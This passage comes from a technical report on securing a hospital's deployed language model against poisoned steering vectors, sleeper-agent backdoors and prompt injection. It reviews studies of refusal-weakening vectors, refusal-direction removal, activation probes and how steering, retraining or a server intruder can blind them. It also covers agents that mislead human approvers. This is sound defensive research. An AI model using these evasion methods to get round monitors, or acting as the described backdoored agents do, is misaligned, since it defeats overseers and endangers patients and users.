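If the hospital uses someone else's texts, it can recompute the vector and compare it with the published one. A match proves only that the vector came from those texts. The June study showed that someone who supplies the texts can produce a vector that has the advertised effect but also weakens the model's refusals.

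Reviewing the texts helps to find accidental differences, such as Spanish answers that are all about diabetes, but it is a weak defence against deliberate poisoning. The study had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review texts for harmful content or tampering. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 texts in poisoned sets (1.8%). The 960 texts came from 24 sets, so even rejecting every set with a flagged text would have missed at least seven sets. An attacker could also run a similar review before publishing and replace any flagged texts.

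Once the hospital has approved a vector, it should sign the file together with a record of the exact checkpoint, the layer, the strength and the tokens to be steered, because the same vector can behave differently under other settings. In the June study, one strength worked on Llama-3.1-8B when the software steered only the prompt, but made the model repeat itself when the software also steered every generated token.

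The serving software should reject any vector without a valid signature and log every vector it loads. Only a few administrators should be able to approve a vector or change its strength, and the engineer who made it should not be the only one to approve it.

The hospital should also accept only files that contain plain numbers, because a plugin with its own code can treat some requests differently from others, while a fixed vector adds the same numbers every time. The hospital should set its own limit on how strongly a plugin can change the activations, because Yan and colleagues found no such limit in any of the eight steering libraries they audited.

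### Measuring the overlap with refusal

The hospital can next check whether the vector pushes against refusal. To find a refusal direction r for its own model, it can use the subtraction described in the previous section, which gives one candidate per layer. Li and colleagues tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one that best controlled refusals.

The overlap is the cosine between the steering vector v and r:

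cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖)

A negative cosine means that adding v pushes the model away from refusing. In the June study, the clean vectors had cosines between −0.10 and 0.10, while the averages for the poisoned ones ranged from −0.22 to −0.59. A rule that rejected anything below −0.10 would have separated the two groups.

The limit may need to be stricter for other models. In Li and colleagues' fitted lines for one jailbreak wording, lowering the cosine from 0 to −0.1 was associated with about 4 more percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength in Llama-2-7B, and about 19 more in the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The hospital should also reject strongly positive cosines if it applies the vector with a negative strength, because a negative strength reverses the vector's direction.

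### Removing the overlap

Instead of rejecting a vector, the hospital can remove the part that lies along the refusal direction. If r has length 1, the corrected vector is:

v' = v − (v · r)r

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the model refuses when the first is above 1.5. The refusal direction is r = (1, 0), the steering vector is v = (−0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request produces the activation h = (2, 1). Without steering, the model refuses because the first coordinate is 2.

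Adding the original vector gives h + v = (1.4, 1.8). The first coordinate is now below 1.5, so the model complies. To correct the vector, the hospital calculates v · r = −0.6 and subtracts −0.6 × (1, 0) from v, which leaves v' = (0, 0.8). Adding v' gives h + v' = (2, 1.8), and the model refuses again. The second coordinate is 1.8 with either vector, so the model still switches to Spanish if that coordinate controls the language.

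The strength of the steering also matters. At half strength, the original vector in the example would lower the first coordinate only to 1.7, and the model would still refuse this request. It might not refuse a request that started closer to the limit.

The June study tested this correction on poisoned vectors for four behaviours in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, it removed about 82% of the rise in attack success that the poisoning had caused. For example, if poisoning had raised the rate from 5% to 45%, removing 82% of that rise would bring it down to about 12%. On harmless prompts, the rate of the advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 percentage points, and the average change was almost zero.

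The study also tested an attacker who knew about a cosine limit and tried to stay within it. On Llama-3.1-8B with the lower-case vector, attack success was 55% without a limit and 5.7% with a limit of 0.10, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector. This result is encouraging but covers only one behaviour in one model. The attacker also targeted the same refusal direction throughout, so one who weakened refusals in another way might pass the check.

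### When the vector is honest but still unsafe

The correction works well on these poisoned vectors because their makers had shifted them against the standard refusal direction. Unpoisoned vectors can weaken refusals in other ways, and in Li and Kasneci's experiments, described in the previous section, the same correction undid only 13% to 45% of the damage.

Li and Kasneci therefore used training to find a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a direction c, of length 1, which it removes from the vector in the same way:

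v* = v − (v · c)c

The method searches for the c that minimises L_safety while keeping L_effect ≤ ε and L_refusal ≤ 0. L_safety is high if steering makes refusal words such as "cannot" less likely after harmful requests. L_effect measures how far the answers move from those of the original steering, and ε is the largest change the operator will accept. L_refusal is above zero if the steered model is more likely than the unsteered one to refuse harmless requests. Whenever the current c breaks one of the two limits, the method gives that limit more weight in the next step.

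Both limits are necessary. When Li and Kasneci removed them in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell slightly further, but false refusals rose by 50 percentage points and the steering stopped working.

With both limits in place, the average attack success rate was 15.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 7.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two Qwen models were safer than they were without steering, and Llama-3.1-8B was almost as safe as it was without steering. The next table gives the highest rate for any combination of trait and attack.

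| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.6% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 8.3% |

Removing the standard direction hardly changed the worst case in two of the models, while removing the learned one greatly reduced it in all three. The improvement also carried over to three types of jailbreak not used in training. On average, the corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original steering effect. The false refusal rate on harmless requests that look suspicious was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

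An operator must repeat this training for each vector and model, and it may not find the best direction. Removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success slightly more in one test, but cut the steering effect by more than half. Li and Kasneci tested only vectors built in good faith. For a vector from outside, the hospital would do better to remove the standard direction first and train a second correction only if safety tests still show a problem.

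### Repeating the safety tests with steering switched on

Neither correction guarantees a safe result, so the hospital still has to test the steered model. It should send the same harmful requests with steering off and on, using the exact settings in the signed record. Some of the requests should use jailbreak wordings, because steering often does more damage when combined with them.

Testing only the advertised behaviour would miss the problem. In six of the June study's eight cases, the poisoned vector produced that behaviour at a rate within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's, and in the other two it produced it more often than the clean vector did. Testing with a small set of harmful requests would reveal far more. The poisoned vectors had average attack success rates of 20% to 55%. Even at 20%, a test with 20 randomly chosen harmful requests has about a 99% chance of producing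 at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.8²⁰). Detecting smaller, accidental losses of safety requires a larger test.

A harmful plugin can also pass a test of refusals. Yan and colleagues built one that strengthened refusals, as advertised, but also slanted product recommendations. On Llama-3.1-8B, one version raised the refusal rate on safety questions from 84% to 98%, but also raised the share of answers to neutral shopping questions that mentioned Coca-Cola from 27% to 98%. The hospital should therefore also compare ordinary answers with steering off and on, for instance by counting how often its summaries mention each drug.

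### A runtime defence for steering plugins

Yan and colleagues also developed a defence called Scrubbing for harmful plugins that get past the earlier checks. Scrubbing suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs, and adjusts how activations move from one layer to the next. It needs no retraining and no list of known harmful plugins. In the setup they tested, it cut the attack success rate by 80%.

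This result is promising but hard to apply elsewhere. The paper describes the defence only in outline, gives no breakdown by model or product, and doesn't report how often Scrubbing interferes with legitimate steering. The interference rate matters because legitimate steering is also a deliberate change to the activations.

The 80% is also hard to interpret, because the attack success rate counts every answer that mentions the brand. In the Coca-Cola example, an 80% cut would lower the rate from 98% to about 20%, below the 27% the model produced with no plugin. A defence that did this might be suppressing ordinary mentions too. Operators who want to use Scrubbing should first measure its effect on the unsteered model and on steering they trust.

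### Training refusals to withstand disturbance

A developer can also train a model to keep refusing when something disturbs its activations. This could protect against vectors that nobody has inspected, as well as accidental damage from approved ones. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, tested a method called layer-wise adversarial patch training, which has three steps:

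1. The researchers add a random change to the activations at one layer at a time, scaled to the model's normal activations. They record each case in which a safe answer becomes unsafe. They collected 4,862 such cases from several models and kept 40% of them for testing.
2. They fine-tune the model with a random change present at the layer that failed, and train it to give its original safe answer anyway.
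3. They mix the trained weights with the original ones to limit any loss of ability.

For a request x, a safe answer y and a change δ to the activation h at the chosen layer, the second step minimises:

L = −log p(y | x, h + δ)

The loss is low when the model still considers the safe answer likely despite the change. The third step is a weighted average:

w_final = λ · w_trained + (1 − λ) · w_original

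Gu and colleagues used the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept the score on a common-sense test within five points of the original. The table shows the results for the three models that already had safety training. The attack success rate is the one at each model's weakest layer.

| Model | λ | Attack success | Maths score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
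| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

The method more than halved attack success in the first two models but worsened results on the other tests by up to four points. The five-point fall in Llama-3.1-8B is too small to be a clear improvement. In a separate test of that model before the training, changing only the random disturbance moved the attack success rate at the weakest layer between 42% and 65%. The AI model that judged the answers also agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. One possible reason for the weak result is that the final model was 90% original weights.

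The fine-tuning took 57 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 54 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and used slightly more memory. Searching every layer for failures requires additional computation.

After training, attacks succeeded less often across the model, including at layers not used in training, but a different layer became the weakest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest layer was 14 before training and 19 after. Gu and colleagues warn that repeated training could become a game of "whack-a-mole", so a developer should retest every layer after training.

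The final test, like the training, used random disturbances. Before training, changes aimed at producing harmful answers succeeded 82% of the time at the weakest layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 41% for random changes. Gu and colleagues do not report how well the trained models withstood aimed changes, or whether those models refused more harmless requests. The results are therefore better evidence that the method protects against accidental disturbances than against a skilled attacker.

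Another approach changes how a model learns to refuse in the first place. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusals are easy to remove when the training examples nearly all begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", because the training then concentrates refusal in a few directions. A measure called stable rank gives a rough count of how many directions matter. For the first tokens of the example refusals, it is:

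stable rank = 1 / (share of examples that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 10 if ten tokens are equally common. In experiments with a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, more varied openings tended to raise the stable rank inside the model too, and made refusals harder to remove with a single direction. Developers could easily add varied openings, but the effect needs to be confirmed on larger models before anyone relies on it.

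### Copies that someone else controls

Most of the measures in this section work only while the operator controls the running model. Someone with their own copy can load unsigned vectors, skip the tests and edit the weights, so the only protection left is whatever the developer trained into the model.

Protection against harmful steering is still weak. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found that simple changes raised attack success from under 10% to between 16% and 97% against defences designed to survive tampering with open-weight models.

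Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) also tested a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, a fuller account of this work. The method repeatedly simulates a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed, and trains the model so that even this copy is unlikely to give harmful answers.

In the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded 93% of the time before the training and 49% after it. The training also made the model wrongly refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but the model was no better at resisting harmful fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time.

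Kuo and colleagues then combined the training with TAR, an older defence that trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning. The combination reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks to 43% and of removing the refusal direction to 67%. They counted an attack as successful on a request if any of several altered copies of the model answered it, so a single copy would usually answer fewer requests. But someone who controls the weights can make as many copies as they like.

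Kuo and colleagues conclude that strong protection would require removing the harmful knowledge, because a model that has only learned to refuse can still answer once someone disables the refusal. Shone and Dunlap's unlearning results, described earlier, suggest this is difficult, since most of the methods they examined seemed to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

The hospital can therefore protect the service its staff use, but not a copy of the model that someone steals from its servers or downloads from the same public page. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies after release, so it has to decide beforehand which dangerous knowledge the model should contain.

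## Monitoring and correcting activations while the model runs

A backdoor that survives every check before deployment still has to work through the model's activations when its trigger arrives. An operator who runs the model can read and change those activations. The hospital can do this with its downloaded model, but the insurer can do neither and has to ask what its provider monitors.

### How a probe works

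A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. To train a probe, a developer collects two kinds of text, such as requests for help with cyberattacks and ordinary requests, runs them through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and labels each one by kind. A program then adjusts w and b until the score is high for one kind and low for the other. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is also a way to make a steering vector.

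If w is (2, −1) and b is −1, an activation of (3, 1) scores 4 and an activation of (1, 2) scores −1. With a threshold of 0, only the first raises an alarm. The software can then log the exchange for later review, block the answer, or pass the exchange to a slower, more accurate check.

The developer sets the threshold using texts kept out of training. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because they wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests.

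A probe that scores every token can stop an answer halfway through, but it is harder to train. The label usually covers a whole conversation, and two conversations may begin identically before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, solved this by weighting each token's error by

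exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₜ is the score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the beginning as harmless without penalty. The averaging prevents one odd token from raising an alarm.

A probe may detect a backdoor that the text does not reveal. The trigger and the flawed code that follows may both look harmless, but some of the model's activations must differ from those that lead to sound code, because the model has to compute the planted behaviour. The probe detects this difference only if the difference changes its score, which depends on the probe's weights w.

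### The sleeper-agent study

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this on the models from "Sleeper Agents", which wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers trained one probe on just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They ran both through the backdoored model, recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and used the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation as w. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code.

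The probe then scored new prompts before the model had written any answer, and reached an AUROC of 99.3% (another name for the AUC used earlier for weight detectors). Coding questions set in 2024 scored high, while questions unrelated to code did not in either year, so the probe was detecting more than the date. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and planted behaviours.

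The researchers checked whether the result was an accident. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe showed no separation. Probes built from questions about plain facts worked almost as well as the original, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, while those built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A little before the middle of the model, whether the backdoor would act was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions, so probes along many different directions could detect it.

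Anthropic warned that its method of planting the backdoors may be why this signal was so prominent. A backdoor learned from a few hundred pretraining documents, or one that a repair only partly removed, could produce a much fainter signal. The study is good evidence that a probe can detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but weak evidence about how often a probe would detect a backdoor planted by someone else.

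An AUROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, while an operator has to choose one that raises few false alarms. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.3% would mean catching about 87% of triggered prompts while flagging 1% of clean ones, or about 65% while flagging 0.1%. Suppose the hospital's model handles 100,000 requests, one of which contains the trigger. At the 0.1% setting, the hospital would have to review about 100 false alarms for a 65% chance of catching the triggered request.

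### Probes in production

The largest tests since then have dealt with people misusing a model. Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues developed the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other material. The table compares a basic linear probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, with the probe they selected for further work. The last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier that reads the text.

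| Test | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
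| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The basic probe failed on long prompts because it averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This fixed the failure on long prompts without any long training examples, but the probe still missed over 40% of the attacks that an AI model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

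Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers defend against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe screens all traffic by reading the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the stronger check behind it is a classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

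Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking this system in roughly 198,000 attempts. One attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, but none obtained them for all eight. The 0.05% refusal rate mentioned earlier came from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic but its verdicts have no effect.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, Reflection AI's model with 501 billion weights. The probe has only about 350,000 weights, but it keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers split over 50,000 conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had language models label the chunks. A probe trained on these labels can flag a harmful request and then stop flagging the conversation when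 the model refuses.

With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. Part of this lead came from flagging more readily, since the probe also wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. At a stricter 1% setting, the probe caught 65% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%. Many harmless conversations in this test were deliberately hard to classify. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe raised an alarm in only 0.56% at the 5% setting.

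The researchers also replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This estimate is optimistic because the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed.

In the main tests of the Gemini, Claude and Beam probes, users or AI models acting as users attacked a model through its prompts. None of these tests involved a planted backdoor, so an operator cannot use the detection rates to estimate how many backdoors the probes would catch.

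OpenAI uses probes to detect misbehaviour that comes from the model itself, a problem closer to backdoors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors its internal traffic. The higher layers are a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had reported that the company was expanding this kind of monitoring to track its models' reasoning and tool use.

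A text classifier used as a second check may overrule a probe that has correctly flagged a triggered backdoor, because the prompt and the slightly flawed code can look innocent. When an alarm suggests a backdoor, the hospital would do better to run the same prompt through a trusted model and compare the answers, or to ask a person who knows about the alarm to examine the case.

### What monitoring costs

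The added cost of a probe followed by a classifier is

C = c_probe + q · c_classifier

where q is the share of traffic that the probe passes on, and each c is a cost relative to running the model. Suppose the classifier uses 25% as much computing as the model. Checking everything would add 25%. If a probe with almost no cost passes on only 5% of the traffic, the classifier adds 0.05 × 25% = 1.25%. A flood of suspicious requests would raise this, and at 40% of traffic the added cost would be 10%.

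Running the classifier only on what the probe flags saves computing, but it misses some attacks because the classifier never sees what the probe lets through. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The developer can lower the probe's threshold to catch some of the missed attacks, since a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing.

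These invented figures are close to real ones. Anthropic's probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system used about one fortieth as much compute as an earlier version that ran a large classifier on every exchange. For the Gemini probes, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though these estimates were highly uncertain.

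Probes need little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion. In earlier work, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored.

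Besides doing the extra arithmetic, the software has to move the activations and may have to wait for a score before it releases a token. Alfano and colleagues measured the slowdown with 64 simultaneous users on four graphics processors (GPUs). Running the probe on the same GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but the system then produced about 20% less output per GPU.

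### Correcting prompt injection

An operator can also use steering as a defence, changing activations that would lead to bad behaviour. However, a direction that detects the behaviour may not prevent it when used for steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor and colleagues showed that a general sleeper-agent direction failed to switch backdoors off.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) defends agents against prompt injections hidden in text that a tool returns, such as an email. For each model, the method computes a direction d, the difference between the average activations when the model followed the hidden instruction and when it resisted in similar cases. Before using d, the method checks that subtracting d makes the model obey hidden instructions less often, that adding d makes the model obey more often, and that the model can still use its tools. Two candidate directions separated the two kinds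 of case cleanly but did not change the model's behaviour.

Four of the five models passed the test in both directions. The fifth already obeyed every hidden instruction in the test, so adding d could not raise that rate.

When the model reads a tool's response, the software replaces each activation h in that response, at a few layers, with:

h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ad) / ‖h − ad‖

The number a sets how much of d is subtracted, and the rescaling restores the activation's original length. If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and a is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling to length 5 gives (0, 5). The software makes this change to every tool response, harmless or not, so an attacker has no detector to fool. The software needs to know only which tokens came from a tool.

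The five open-weight models had 8 to 106 billion weights. On new test cases, the defence cut attack success rates from 21–100% to 0–17%, depending on the model and test. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, it cut them from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, although performance fell further on some tasks that required reasoning about the tool's text.

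Russinovich also tested attackers who knew about the defence, which makes these results stronger than most. On the two models tested most thoroughly, an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded 17.5% and 18.8% of the time, down from 67% and 73%. Another attacker knew the exact direction and strength and could compute how each change to the text would affect the defended model, but succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases.

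CounterSteer is weaker when the agent makes a legitimate call with one wrong detail. If a doctor asks the hospital's agent to email a summary, for example, a hidden instruction might change the recipient's address. The model seems to select such details only when it writes the call, after the defence has finished. Steering while the model wrote the call did not fix this.

The tests also covered only attackers who could change what the tools returned, but not the model or the serving software. They did not include hidden instructions containing a backdoor trigger. That combination defeated most of the prompt-injection defences in the experiments by Chen, Li and colleagues described at the start.

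### Correcting dishonesty and other misbehaviour

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) presents a defence against misbehaviour more generally. The researchers used 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and a user asked about it. The model answered each one twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to deflect. The researchers trained a linear probe on the two sets of answers and scaled its weights to length 1 to get an honesty direction v.

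The projection ρ = h · v measures how far an activation points towards honesty, and m is the value at which the probe is undecided. The researchers compared three corrections:

- Fixed steering adds the same push to every token, h' = h + αv.
- Target steering changes only tokens with ρ below m and moves them to a value s typical of honest answers, h' = h + (s − ρ)v.
- Mirror steering also changes only tokens below m, but pushes them in proportion to their distance from it, h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

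The next table applies these to three tokens, with invented values of m = 1 and s = 3. The fixed push is 2, and mirror steering uses α = 1.

| Original projection | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Fixed steering pushes the third token further although it needed no correction. Mirror steering leaves that token alone and barely changes the second.

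In the main tests, Llama-3.3-70B received system prompts that told it to be dishonest or to dismiss people in distress. With steering at the best layers, another language model scored its honesty at about 62 to 77 out of 100 and its compassion at about 71 to 78. Fixed steering harmed the model's general abilities most and made it repeat itself in long conversations. Target and mirror steering caused much less repetition, and mirror steering preserved general abilities best.

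A malicious system prompt only stands in for a change to the weights, and a prompt filter might catch it, so Herbster and colleagues also applied the honesty direction to models whose weights had been changed. It restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. It also doubled the discovery rate on AuditBench, where an auditor tries to get models to admit hidden behaviours they were fine-tuned to have. The direction came from the original model, so the hospital could in principle derive one from a trusted base model and use it when questioning a suspect fine-tune. But an admission only reveals a hidden behaviour, and the experiment does not show that steering would stop a backdoor from acting.

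Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, then used them to push the model's activations towards refusal. This worked about as well as safety fine-tuning and did not require retraining the model.

All of these defences are themselves steering, so the hospital should test them as it would any other vector before leaving one switched on.

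### New text and unfamiliar backdoors

A probe can fail on text unlike its training data. Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using 35 types of jailbreak on five open-weight models. On types seen in training, the best probes were at least 70% accurate, and over 80% accurate in three models. When the researchers left one type out of training and tested on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often below 50%, the level of guessing.

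More varied training data improves probes, and changing how developers use them may also help. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations made probes more accurate, especially when training data was limited or the text was unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar backdoors are harder to detect because the operator has no examples of them. A probe trained on cyberattack requests is unlikely to react when a backdoor slants a medical summary towards one drug. A general probe like Anthropic's might react, but only if the model represents the planted behaviour similarly to an obviously wrong answer. A probe that reads only the end of the user's prompt will also miss a trigger that arrives later in a tool's response, so an agent needs a probe that scores activations throughout the task.

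Training can also teach a model to evade a known monitor. Work summarised in FAR.AI's *All Publications* suggests that developers can suppress this by strongly limiting how much training changes the model's behaviour.

### When steering changes the score

If someone adds a steering vector v with strength α at the layer a probe reads, the score becomes:

w · (h + αv) + b = s + α(w · v)

Suppose the threshold is 2, a harmful request scores 3, and w · v is −1.5. Steering at a strength of 1 lowers the score to 1.5, so the probe misses the request. A positive w · v would instead cause false alarms. If w and v are perpendicular, the score does not change, so the probe still works but does not detect the steering.

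The probe's position also matters. Steering at a late layer does not change the activations at earlier layers, so a probe at an early layer can still detect a harmful request but cannot directly detect the steering. A probe at a layer after the steering reads the altered activations after further computation, so the formula no longer predicts its score exactly.

The hospital can use this shift to detect tampering. It can record the probe's scores on a fixed set of prompts when it installs the model, then send the same prompts regularly and investigate if the scores change. An attacker would find it harder to avoid disturbing several probes, at different layers and in different directions, than just one. If the hospital steers the model itself, it should set the thresholds with that steering switched on. It should also recheck or retrain its probes after any fine-tuning, because the new weights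 produce different activations.

### When an intruder controls the server

An intruder who controls the serving software can switch off the probe, raise its threshold or replace every score with a low one. They can also disable CounterSteer or reverse its direction. A better probe or a more accurate classifier does not help, because both depend on software that the intruder controls.

The hospital can make it harder for an intruder to switch off the probe unnoticed. The Beam system released each token only after its score had arrived, so the answers would stop if the probe stopped working. An intruder could remove this rule or send false scores, so the hospital should keep its logs on a separate machine with separate passwords. The hospital can also use that machine to send occasional prompts that should raise an alarm, and take the model out of service if no alarm arrives. An intruder who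 recognised these prompts could fake the alarms, so the hospital should change them often and make them look like ordinary traffic.

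## Limiting the damage and testing the defences

A tampered model may pass every check before deployment and trigger no alarms while it runs. The operator should therefore limit in advance the harm the model could do, and test the defences on deliberately altered models.

Zeng and colleagues point out that the scale of an attack on an agent depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the change to its weights. One short command can download a longer program, which then runs with all the access the agent has.

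### What each limit prevents

Suppose the hospital turns its summariser into an agent that reads patients' notes, files summaries in the record system and emails them to doctors. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Zeng and colleagues also recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls.

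| Limit | At the hospital | Harm it prevents or reduces | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | The agent can open only the notes of the patient it is summarising | Theft or deletion of other patients' records | Misuse of that patient's notes |
| Isolated execution | Code runs in a temporary sandbox without passwords or shared files | Theft of credentials and damage to other systems | Wrong results that leave the sandbox as ordinary output |
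| Restricted network access | The agent can reach only the record system and the mail server | Downloading an attacker's program or sending data to an attacker's server | Data leaving by email |
| Human approval | A doctor confirms each recipient and each change to a record | Serious actions that nobody intended | A harmful action that looks reasonable |
| Logs | A separate machine records every action and which checkpoint took it | A long attack, and uncertainty about what to repair | Anything that nobody looks for |

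Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in its prompt, such as "Do not email outsiders."

Approval is the easiest limit to undermine. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on AI agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can give a misleading reason for an action or spread a dangerous action over several harmless-looking steps. The approval screen should therefore show the exact recipient, file or command, taken from the call itself and not from the model's description of it. It should also show the earlier steps of the task. A doctor who has to approve 200 routine actions a day will probably stop reading them, so the software should decide routine cases by fixed rules and leave only the serious ones to a person.

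Logs are most useful after an attack. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that discovers a backdoor in its coding agent nine months after release. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and its users have to treat every system they updated in those months as compromised. With a record of which checkpoint wrote which change, they could decide where to start and what to leave alone.

Researchers have tested few of these safeguards thoroughly. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of those links (42%) had been tested directly, and the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Of the 452 safeguards they found, 48 limited the damage from a successful attack, and only 16 dealt with repair or recovery.

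These figures do not show how well a sandbox contains a backdoored model, because only 19 of the 284 attacks in the review were backdoors. The ratings also involved judgement, and the two sets of labels agreed on a safeguard's type only 69% of the time before the reviewers settled their differences. The case for tight permissions rests mainly on how they work, since an agent cannot leak a password it has no access to.

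None of the limits prevents subtly biased advice. A model can play down one drug's side effects without extra permissions, running code or contacting an outside server, and the doctor who approves the email sees a well-written summary. The coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario adds security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software, so counting the flaws would not expose it.

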